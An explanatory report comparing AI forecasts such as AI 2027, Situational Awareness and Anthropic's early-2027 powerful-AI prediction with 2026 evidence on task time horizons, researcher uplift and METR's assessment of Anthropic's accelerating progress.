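Outside reviewers disagreed about which parts of the scenario had held up best. Johannes Haus, a consultant, runs an independent tracker that divides the scenario into separate claims. About a year after publication, it listed 53 predictions, of which 27 were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four were behind. Another 13 showed only early signs, and nine were not yet testable. The 27 successes made up 51% of all predictions, or 87% of those with a clear verdict. Haus nevertheless said that most capability predictions were running behind, while dangers had tended to arrive on time or early. For example, Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities about a year before a comparable AI appears in the scenario.

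Mythos also impressed the forecasting company FutureSearch, whose staff had contributed a more cautious forecast to the original project. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) noted that Mythos's hacking skills had emerged as a side effect of better coding, as in the scenario, and that Anthropic had limited access to about 40 organisations. It also compared the scenario's purge of people sympathetic to AI safety with the US government's attempt to exclude Anthropic from federal contracts. That parallel is loose, since the scenario described individuals losing their jobs inside a company. Nobody had decided in advance what would count as a match, and a long story gives readers many chances to find one. FutureSearch acknowledged that a story is hard to score and moved its median forecast for superhuman coders by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

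MIT Technology Review made its own check in December 2026, which Newsroom America summarised in *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026). The magazine found the scenario largely right about revenue, power use, spending on data centres, and AI's coding and hacking abilities. It judged the scenario weaker on AI's effects on society. The stock market had not risen 30%, and no crowd of 10,000 had protested against AI in Washington. Haus's tracker, by then expanded to 66 items, had put the pace at about 0.7 until a few weeks earlier.

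AI 2027's pace below 1 puts it among the minority of forecasts that ran a little too fast, though it was a deliberately early scenario and not a statement of what its writers expected on average. Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the same period. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had done somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggested reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

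Sceptics might have predicted much the same early events. A critic of *Checking in on AI-2027* argued that even a committed sceptic would not have expected a much larger error in 2025, since the writers made those predictions only months ahead. Another reader accepted most of the story up to the end of 2026 and disagreed only with the part where AI research stops needing people. If such sceptics would have given the early events nearly the same probabilities, those events are only weak evidence for the scenario. The grading would still help set the scenario's speed, but it could not show that the later part of the story is right.

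### The scorecards for *Situational Awareness*

Readers have graded an older forecast in a similar way. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". A scorecard two years later rated eight of its claims. It listed three as on track, including rapid growth in computing power and investment, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

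The wrong claim was that open-source AI would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret methods. Freely downloadable Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. Aschenbrenner's essay could also mean only that the best models would stay proprietary, which was still true. The grader chose the broader meaning because Aschenbrenner's case for treating AI research as a state secret depended on it. An evaluation in March 2026 had instead named revenue as the clearest miss, since it was at most $60 billion a year and the essay had predicted $100 billion by mid-2026.

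These verdicts are easier to read than a pace multiplier but harder to turn into a date, because "on track" doesn't indicate how much earlier or later AGI should arrive. Like Haus's tracker, the two-year scorecard has an advantage over the AI Futures Project's own gradings because it lists in advance what would change its verdicts. For example, the claim about open-source AI would go back to "open" if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

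Both forecasts predicted a determined, state-led Chinese effort to catch up, but there was no clear evidence of one by mid-2026. This matters to more than one part of AI 2027, because the race with China is the main reason its characters do not slow down.

### Where the rival camps agreed

Three of the scenario's writers published a joint article in Asterisk in November 2025 with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do virtually everything top humans can. Until then, automating one part of research would only shift the delay to another part. They also agreed that AI with such abilities would not be normal if it arrived within a decade, and that it probably would not arrive before 2029.

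Their remaining dispute was about what happens when AI automates AI research. AI 2027 predicted a rapid rise to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a lack of real-world data and other outside obstacles to limit that rise, but acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if AI improved itself this way. That makes automated research a much better test of the two views than revenue or benchmark scores.

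The missed social predictions are also some evidence for the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect regulation and other obstacles to delay AI's effects even when its abilities grow quickly. Capabilities did grow faster than their effects spread. One could reply that AI 2027 also expected normal diffusion before AGI, but it predicted the stock-market rise and the protest for that earlier period, so both still count as misses.

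### The November update

A year after the joint article, Lifland and colleagues, who wrote AI 2027, no longer held the view on dates that they had shared with their rivals. In November 2026 they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They relied most on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario.

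This was a serious failure for the group's own model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. A rival model that had given it 40% would now be favoured by a Bayes factor of more than 10. The group could not say with confidence why its model had been wrong. When it kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for AI that could replace a company's human researchers became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

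The size of the surprise depends on an uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, and much of its evidence came from Anthropic. The November comparison also used only AI's effect on its own development, while the August range averaged many measures. In February the related measure of uplift had been the furthest behind. Time horizons were less dramatic. The group's April 2025 model, run at the scenario's speed, had implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours, at only a 50% success rate and on a newer set of tasks.

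Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also objected that METR's finding concerns the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mainly doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. They expect that step to require data from other fields, which is slow to collect. Someone who already thought AI research could be automated soon, but that general superintelligence would take much longer, would have little reason to change their forecast. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments probably explained part of Anthropic's acceleration.

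By December, Kokotajlo described the scenario as "roughly on track", with some developments ahead and others behind. The next check may be harder, because many of the scenario's later events happen inside companies. MIT Technology Review warned, according to Newsroom America, that companies might stop releasing their best models if these became more valuable for internal research than as products. Outsiders would then lose the test scores and revenue figures that most of the gradings relied on.

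## Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, turned into dated milestones

AI 2027 tells a story in which events happen earlier than most of its writers expected. Anthropic presented a similar date as its own expectation, but said little about what should happen before then, apart from a claim about how much code AI would write. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, worked out the milestones that Anthropic's prediction seemed to require. He thought the prediction very unlikely to come true, so he also published his own forecast for 2026 and described how different results would change his mind.

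### How "could" became "we expect"

In October 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. The essay was about the benefits of such AI, and he set timing aside after that sentence.

His statements in early 2025 varied. The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) quoted him as saying at the Davos meeting in January, "I don't know if it'll be 2027." He added that it could plausibly take longer, though probably not much longer. But when arguing for controls on chip exports, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. After the Paris AI summit in February, Anthropic published a statement that gave the date as "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly no later than 2030.

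In its 6 March 2025 response to a White House request for advice on AI policy, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a post about the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to Amodei's essay, which had made only a weaker claim. The post changed "could" to "will" and ended the window in early 2027 instead of at the end of that year, so powerful AI arriving in November 2027 would fit only the submission.

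Anthropic also wrote more firmly in the submission that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt took this to mean a probability of perhaps 80% by then. That would suggest a fairly high probability by mid-2027 too, though he thought it could be consistent with only 25% by mid-2027.

Other people repeated the stronger version. In *8th March 2025*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted an interview in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had "this notion" that powerful AI would be built in late 2026 or early 2027. Willison usually ignored such statements from companies that were raising money and lobbying, but he took Clark more seriously because of his newsletter. Semafor reported that Amodei expected powerful AI to reach consumers as early as 2026, although the submission and the post contained no promise of a public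 release.

Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held roughly this view. Greenblatt knew of nobody at the company besides Clark and Amodei who expected powerful AI that soon, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later.

In January 2026, two months after Greenblatt's analysis, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further out. He saw a "decent chance" of the shorter period and a "very strong chance" that it would come within a few years. The shorter period runs from January 2027 to January 2028, so the window had moved later, although Amodei did not withdraw the earlier date.

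### What powerful AI would have to do

The powerful AI that Amodei described exceeds Nobel Prize winners and runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It can use a computer in every way a person can and work alone for days or weeks at a time. The definition in the submission is a little weaker, because it requires only that the AI match Nobel Prize winners and does not mention the copies or their speed. Greenblatt used the description in Amodei's essay because Anthropic had referred readers to it.

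He inferred that such an AI could fully or almost fully automate AI R&D, advancing AI without human help at least about as fast as human researchers would have. In most scientific fields, it could also take over nearly all the remote work at any one company or laboratory, though there might not be enough computing power to do this everywhere at once. It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to handle perhaps a quarter of that work in the United States.

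The prediction could also be read more narrowly, as describing an AI that is smarter than any Nobel Prize winner but lacks the variety of thinking found in a large research staff. Such an AI could do any single job but could not replace the whole staff. Greenblatt rejected this reading because Anthropic also calls powerful AI "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Greenblatt would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities at the start of July 2027. This rule is generous because it extends "early 2027" to half a year, and any one of the three abilities would be enough to avoid a clear failure. AI R&D automation should be the easiest to judge, because AI companies will automate their own research as soon as they can and their employees will notice. Other jobs may take longer, since AI must first learn how each employer works. The prediction would still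 be true if a company kept its powerful AI secret, but Greenblatt expected strong public evidence to appear soon afterwards.

Anthropic did not attach a probability to the date. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, while "could" might mean 25%, and Greenblatt assumed about 50%. If early 2027 is the company's median, it must also see a substantial chance that powerful AI will arrive well before then, which Greenblatt put at more than 25% for the period before October 2026. He therefore meant his timeline to represent Anthropic's median expectation, not its most optimistic one.

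### Working back from March 2027

Greenblatt assumed that progress would be fairly smooth and that a company would finish training powerful AI at the start of March 2027. He used the AI 2027 scenario as a template because in it AI greatly speeds up AI research, which he thought would very likely be necessary to reach powerful AI that early.

He placed powerful AI halfway between two of the scenario's milestones: an AI better than the best human AI researchers and an AI better than people at all remote work. The scenario reaches that halfway point in September 2027. He estimated that in October 2025 the real world was about four months behind the scenario. For example, the scenario had AI speeding up AI research by about 1.25x that month, and he thought the true figure was 1.1x or lower.

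From June 2025 to September 2027, the scenario takes 27 months. The lag removes four of these and the earlier endpoint removes six, so the same progress has to fit into the 17 months from October 2025 to March 2027:

(27 − 10)/27 = 17/27 ≈ 0.63

Greenblatt rounded 17/27 to 0.6, so ten months of the story would have to happen in about six. That requires events to move about 1.6 times (27/17) as fast as in the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo later measured the pace of events in 2025 at 0.65 times the story's, so events would have had to move about two and a half times as fast as they did that year.

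In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human coders six months before it reaches Greenblatt's halfway point. After compression, this gap is about three and a half months, which puts the automation of engineering near the end of 2026. Greenblatt interpolated the earlier milestones, assuming that progress would gradually accelerate, and adjusted the details by his own judgement.

| Date | Uplift for research engineers | Tasks that AI completes more often than not |
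|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | About 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | One working day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does research engineering with little or no human help | Nearly all engineering tasks |

In February 2027 AI automates the rest of AI R&D. It is still weaker in other fields, but it quickly reduces the data needed to learn them, and powerful AI follows in March.

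An uplift of 3x means that AI is worth as much to the company as making all its research engineers work three times as fast, including in meetings and on design. Their output may rise less than threefold, because experiments also need computing power. The starting value of 1.3x was higher than Greenblatt believed, but close to the 20–40% speed-up that Anthropic's employees had reported.

The task lengths are how long a competent engineer with the right skills, but no special knowledge of the project, would need for randomly chosen engineering work inside an AI company. Such work is messier than METR's tasks, so Greenblatt guessed that a model's time horizon on it would be half its time horizon on METR's tasks. By that guess, a model with a 16-hour time horizon on METR's tasks would just meet the March milestone.

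He also described projects that would show whether AI had reached each stage. By March 2026, AI would usually be able to speed up a company's software for training or running models as much as an expert could in a few days. By June, it would usually be able to write production-ready software that runs DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model, efficiently on Amazon's Trainium chips. By October or November, it would usually be able to rewrite the compiler for the programming language Rust from scratch in C without losing performance. Projects like these are easier to check than uplift, because someone can give one to an AI and test the result.

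The dates depend little on the estimated lag. If AI had been on the scenario's schedule in October 2025, the compression factor would have been 17/23, or 0.74, and the date for the automation of engineering would have moved by only about three weeks. The endpoint matters more. Greenblatt's rule allows powerful AI to arrive as late as the start of July 2027. Stretching the timeline evenly to that date moves the March 2026 milestones to April and the June ones to August, so a two-month delay in the summer of 2026 would not have contradicted the prediction.

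### The speed the milestones require

The task lengths imply a doubling time for each period:

doubling time = months elapsed / log₂(new length / old length)

From October 2025 to March 2026, the length rises from 1.5 hours to about eight. That is 2.4 doublings in five months, or one every 2.1 months. From March to June, it rises from eight hours to 80, which is 3.3 doublings in three months, or one every 0.9 months.

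Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 5.5 months over the next year or two, though he thought a somewhat shorter one was quite likely. One commenter argued for 3.45 months, pointing out that recent doublings had been faster than the long-run trend, that the Olympiad gold medals fitted the faster rate, and that OpenAI's chief executive expected AI to handle tasks of several days in 2026. The table starts all three forecasts at 1.5 hours.

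| Date | Milestones | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 3.45 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 8 hours | 2.8 hours | 4.1 hours |
| June 2026 | 80 hours | 4.1 hours | 7.5 hours |
| September 2026 | Many months | 6 hours | 14 hours |
| December 2026 | Nearly all tasks | 8.8 hours | 25 hours |

In March 2026 the milestone is only about twice the commenter's figure, a difference within the usual error of METR's estimates. By June it is 11 times the commenter's figure and 20 times Greenblatt's, so even a rough measurement should distinguish between these predictions about the speed of progress, a year before the July 2027 deadline.

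A miss in June would be easier to establish than a success. On METR's scale, Greenblatt's forecast converts to about eight hours and the commenter's to about 15, and METR's tasks could still measure both. The milestone converts to 160 hours, but METR later called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Greenblatt had foreseen that METR might run out of hard tasks by the end of 2026, and planned to rely on other benchmarks and on reports from people who used the models.

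### Why Greenblatt gave the prediction 6%

Greenblatt thought that powerful AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years and that society was badly unprepared for it. He doubted only the early 2027 date. He gave it a probability of about 6%, even after deferring somewhat to Anthropic and others who expected powerful AI very soon.

His main reason was that existing trends were much too slow. He calculated that at the end of 2026, METR's trend would reach 16-hour tasks at a 50% success rate and three-hour tasks at 80%. On real work inside an AI company, that would mean tasks of about one working day at 50%, but the timeline required AI to have taken over all research engineering by then. He also thought AI would need another year or more to reach the top score on several easier benchmarks, and that full automation of engineering would probably come at least a year after that.

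He also expected delays that the trend might not show. METR compares AI with good engineers, but to automate engineering fully, AI must beat the best ones at their hardest tasks. In other fields, AI has often taken more than a year to go from matching a decent professional to matching the very best. Engineering may also require many rarely used skills that are hard to train, so AI could do almost everything an engineer does and still need help. After AI had automated engineering, powerful AI might be another one to four years away.

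Greenblatt considered several reasons why progress might be faster than the trend, including that AI could speed up its own development long before it automated the whole process. But he argued that engineering is only one input to AI research, so even if AI made engineers 10x faster, AI progress might speed up by only about 70%. That would shorten a doubling time of 5.5 months to 3.2 months, but the milestones required a doubling time of less than one month between March and June.

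Time horizons might instead grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that can do long tasks may already have the skills needed for even longer ones. Greenblatt thought this was possible, but the early 2027 prediction would require the effect to appear almost fully within the next two doublings, as time horizons grow from about two hours to eight. Some curves that do this still fit the past data, but a simpler curve fits better. He was also unconvinced that companies would suddenly learn to scale up reinforcement learning in early 2026.

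Greenblatt thought powerful AI by early 2027 would probably require a major breakthrough. He estimated that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happen about once every ten years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the 16 months before March 2027 is about 12%, so his 6% estimate would be reasonable if about half of them came early enough and were large enough to produce powerful AI by then. A commenter thought that more researchers, helped by AI, might bring the next breakthrough within four to six years. At one every five years, the chance of at least one in those 16 months is about 23%, which would roughly double Greenblatt's estimate. Greenblatt also saw good reasons to expect such jumps to become rarer as the field grows, because progress then averages over more separate contributions.

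Another commenter checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that something that has happened n times in a row will happen again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). METR's trend had held for six years, so the chance that it would hold for two more was 7/8 × 8/9, or 78%. If half of the remaining 22% is faster progress, that chance is 11%, and only some of those cases would be fast enough for powerful AI. The calculation uses only the age of the trend and no other information about AI, but it shows that 6% is not unusually low for someone who trusts the trend at all.

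Greenblatt was most persuaded by an argument that did not rely on the trend. In 18 months, AI had gone from hardly doing any software engineering by itself to being fairly good at it, so another 18 months might be enough to automate it fully. Companies had not yet deliberately trained AI for long tasks, and it might improve quickly once they did. He agreed that the trend had a short history and that people might have noticed it only because it happened to look neat. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than 10x as fast by the end of 2026. But even if AI had fully automated engineering by then, he thought powerful AI would probably not arrive by early 2027.

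Some readers thought he was too optimistic about AI. One argued that recent progress came from reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning, that the gains from these were running out, and that progress would plateau by the end of 2025. METR's later measurements show no such plateau.

### What he would conclude from each result

Greenblatt committed himself in advance to a response to four possible results, and said how he thought Anthropic should respond.

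| Result in 2026 | Greenblatt | Anthropic, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Progress matches his forecast, with uplift of 1.75x and nearly day-long tasks by December | Slightly later dates, and a lower chance of AI R&D automation before 2029 | Admit the error and rely more on measured trends |
| The June milestones hold, with uplift of about 3x and tasks of several weeks | Much earlier dates | Somewhat more confidence in its view |
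| Progress beats his forecast but falls short of the milestones | Earlier dates | Probably later dates |
| Progress is clearly slower than his forecast | Later dates, and more doubt that powerful AI is near | A very large change towards later dates |

If progress fell between the two forecasts, the same evidence would lead Greenblatt to expect powerful AI earlier and Anthropic to expect it later, so their views should converge. Greenblatt also expected to move to slightly later dates if his own median forecast came true. This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, because a small chance of a large move towards earlier dates balances the small move towards later ones.

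If the June milestones held, he guessed that he would give AI R&D automation a 20% chance before May 2027 and expect it by about mid-2029. For powerful AI he would give 15% by early 2027, 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. The rise from 6% to 15% implies a Bayes factor of

(15/85) / (6/94) ≈ 2.8

This seems small for a result that he thought so unlikely. AI would still have less than a year to get from two-week tasks to the level of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, but he had already allowed for that difficulty in his 6%. The Bayes factor also depends on how likely the June milestones were if powerful AI arrives on time. By Bayes' rule, that probability is 0.15/0.06, or 2.5, times the overall probability he gave the milestones.

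Greenblatt did not publish the overall probability. It was probably below 30%, because he expected the June milestones to lead to a speed-up of more than 10x by December, and he gave that only a 15% chance. If it was 10%, the June milestones would hold in only 25% of futures with powerful AI by early 2027. In the rest, AI would still be behind the timeline in June and would catch up afterwards. This fits his belief that such an early date probably requires a breakthrough, which could come late.

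On the same assumption, if AI missed the June milestones, he would lower his 6% only to 5%. He would therefore learn little about early 2027 from either result, though a success would still bring his median date much closer. He called these numbers guesses and said he had thought less about powerful AI than about AI R&D automation, so the exact factor deserves little weight.

Someone who expects smooth progress should react much more strongly. Suppose this person gives the June milestones a 70% chance of being met if powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, and a 5% chance if it will not. Success then has a Bayes factor of 14, which would raise a 6% probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to 47%.

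### Whether the milestones represent Anthropic's view

Anthropic never endorsed Greenblatt's milestones. He called them an attempt to state the strongest version of Anthropic's view, asked readers to correct him if he had misunderstood it, and wished the company would publish its own milestones.

Amodei's January 2026 essay supports the two assumptions that matter most. He described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities even as the public's mood changed. He also wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work, and that in as little as one to two years the current generation of AI might build the next by itself. So he seems to have expected roughly the path Greenblatt described. But Greenblatt's timeline reaches AI R&D automation in February 2027, near the early end of Amodei's range. If Amodei thought a later date was more likely, the June 2026 milestones required faster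 progress than his view implied.

Progress could also speed up late for reasons Anthropic could foresee. One commenter noted that by late 2026 the company would have a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, enough to run and train much larger models efficiently. By early 2027, the commenter added, it would have had some time to use them. If those models were much more capable, AI could miss every mid-2026 milestone and still improve very rapidly by the following spring.

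How much a miss in June should count therefore depends on the version of the prediction. In the example above, the milestones had a 70% chance under smooth progress and a 5% chance if powerful AI is not near. If a version with a late jump gives them 10%, a miss has a Bayes factor of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, for smooth progress and 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, for the late jump. Relative to powerful AI not being near, the miss would cut the odds of smooth progress to about a third and barely change the odds of a late jump. Anyone who still defended the early date after a miss would have to rely on a late jump, which Greenblatt thought was rare.

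The submission did include one intermediate prediction of the company's own, that training a single leading AI model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. The commenter who mentioned Google's chips expected only two gigawatts in 2028 and five by the end of 2030. Outsiders can estimate the power use of large data centres, so they could check which forecast was closer. But the result would mainly show how much companies had built, and companies could reach powerful AI with less power than Anthropic projected or fail to reach it with more.

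Some readers doubted that Anthropic still believed its date. One thought it was a slightly outdated company position that would soon be updated or quietly dropped, because Anthropic rarely mentioned it and nobody outside the company could reproduce the reasoning. Another pointed to a report that Anthropic projected revenue of $70 billion for 2028, which seemed far too low for a company with powerful AI. Others replied that companies prefer financial targets they can beat, and that earnings forecasts can't account for an event that transforms the whole economy. The projection is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic expected. A reader who suspected the prediction was hype conceded that giving a specific date was odd, since a vaguer claim would have attracted attention with less risk of a public failure.

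Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. He said that if the prediction proved wrong, he would lose less trust in its supporters provided they had published milestones for 2026 in advance and acknowledged any that were not met.

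## How 2026 compared with those milestones

By early December 2026, the engineering tasks AI could complete were much shorter than Greenblatt's timeline required. But AI may have sped up research as much as the timeline projected for September, and engineers had used it to rewrite some very large programs. Under Greenblatt's rule, the prediction can't fail before July 2027.

### The length of engineering tasks

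METR's results need converting before they can be compared with Greenblatt's milestones for work inside an AI company. He first divided METR's figures by two, and later by two to three, so the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November become 9 to 13.5 hours.

| | Tasks that AI completes half the time |
|---|---|
| March 2026 milestone | 8 hours |
| Greenblatt's forecast for December 2026 | 8.8 hours |
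| Result in November 2026, converted | 9 to 13.5 hours |
| The commenter's faster forecast for December 2026 | 25 hours |
| June 2026 milestone | 80 hours |
| September 2026 milestone | Many months |

AI had therefore passed the March milestone and slightly exceeded Greenblatt's own forecast. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have passed that milestone between the end of August and the start of November, about five to eight months late. If the same rate continues, it will reach the June 2026 milestone between late August and the end of October 2027, after the July deadline.

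The conversion is a guess, but the June result doesn't depend on it. Without the conversion, 27 hours is about a third of the 80 hours required. Even if METR's figure were also too low by a factor of two, a common error for its estimates, AI would reach only 54 hours.

The March result is less certain, because METR's tasks have checkable answers, while much of the work inside a company depends on judgement. If the gap between the two kinds of work were as large as the 33-fold one Naam found at OpenAI, AI would have missed the March milestone too. However, Greenblatt's task lengths already assume an engineer who doesn't know the project, like the contractors METR times, so the figure needs no further reduction for unfamiliarity with the project.

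Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours is a useful comparison because she made it on METR's scale. She had raised the long-run trend's figure only slightly, in case the trend had become faster. By March she thought the forecast was much too low, but the November figure of 27 hours was close to it and well inside her range of 15 to 40 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the match may be partly luck. Still, this small adjustment to the old trend gave a far better forecast than the milestones did.

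### Large programs that are easy to check

Greenblatt's example of a project for late 2026 was rewriting the Rust compiler in C without losing performance. A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run.

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how a team of Claude agents had written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. It could compile the Linux kernel, but the programs it produced ran more slowly than those from a standard compiler with its optimisations switched off. The Claude agents' compiler would therefore have failed the performance part of Greenblatt's test, although it came eight months before his date.

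Later projects were larger. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took one engineer supervising Claude 11 days. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work with AI, which cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

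These projects are close in scale to the late-2026 milestone, but they don't quite meet it. An engineer supervised each rewrite, and the milestone requires AI to succeed more often than not. People tend to publish successes, so a few successful rewrites can't show how often similar attempts fail.

AI could help complete a year of a team's work while its time horizon was about a day because the work was a rewrite, and the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. An AI can run both, compare the results and correct its mistakes thousands of times without asking anyone. Most engineering inside an AI company lacks such a complete test. Having one made Greenblatt's projects easy to score, but it also meant that AI could complete them before reaching the general stage of progress they were supposed to represent.

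### What staff reported about uplift

Greenblatt's uplift milestones were 1.8x for March 2026, almost 3x for June and about 5x for September. Anthropic's staff reported higher figures throughout.

| Date | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff using Claude Opus 4.6 | Mean 2.5x, from 1.3x to 8x |
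| April 2026 | Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview | Mean 4x |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff, informally | About 12x |

On the forum LessWrong, wunan shared a comment pointing out that if the first of these figures were true, even the most aggressive scenarios, including Greenblatt's timeline, would have underestimated progress. The commenter suspected that staff had overestimated their uplift.

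The 4x figure came from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his timelines if the figure were correct, but that its meaning was unclear. One straightforward reading is that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if each technical employee could do four hours of work in every hour without getting tired. His milestones used nearly the same definition, so on that reading AI had passed the June milestone two months early.

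There are good reasons to doubt such reports. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) also reviewed how Anthropic had used a staff survey in its February risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions.

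People may also report how much AI speeds them up, when the more important measure is how much it raises the value of their work. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The speed gain was larger because people also use AI for extra, lower-value work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment.

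Experiments have become less reliable too, but they probably err in the opposite direction. METR lets programmers choose tasks, then randomly decides which ones they may do with AI. METR (2026) reported in February that more programmers were refusing to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed also held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

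A third method starts from what programmers produce. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated that researcher uplift from coding agents alone must then be above 2x, if each new line is worth as much as an old one. Suppose coding accounts for a share s of a researcher's useful work, and extra code can only partly make up for a lack of other work. In a standard economic model,

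uplift = 8^s

With s = 1/3, uplift is 2x, and with s = 1/2 it is 2.8x. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions. AI may write longer or less important code than people do, and either would lower the estimated uplift. Taken at face value, an uplift of 2x to 2.8x would put Anthropic between the March and June milestones at about the predicted time.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these methods shows whether AI research itself has become faster, because programmers could write code much more quickly and still have to wait for experiments to finish. METR examined that question directly in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and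 studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

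Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, for which METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case the estimate based on its models alone is more reliable.

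Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in speed. The unreleased models made that explanation hard to defend. The jump is weak evidence for AI R&D automation, because Anthropic said in the Mythos system card that the advances it could identify came from human researchers.

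METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration applies only to the current pace, because METR thought other factors had contributed more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the private version.

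The redactions make METR's judgement hard to check. According to METR, Anthropic said they removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it. It had also offered a job to one member of the team, who declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticism of the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

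News reports sometimes made the finding sound broader than it was. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and many of the benchmarks behind it were close to their maximum scores. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work.

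### From faster progress to faster researchers

METR's 2x figure can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's uplift milestones, because it measures the speed of AI progress and his milestones measure the speed of research engineers. Cotra explained why researchers must have sped up by much more than 2x if AI doubled the pace of progress.

AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half of all progress, and computing power still grows at its old rate. For AI to make overall progress A times as fast, software must improve 2A − 1 times as fast as before. For example, if overall progress becomes twice as fast, software must improve three times as fast, because the growth of computing power has not sped up.

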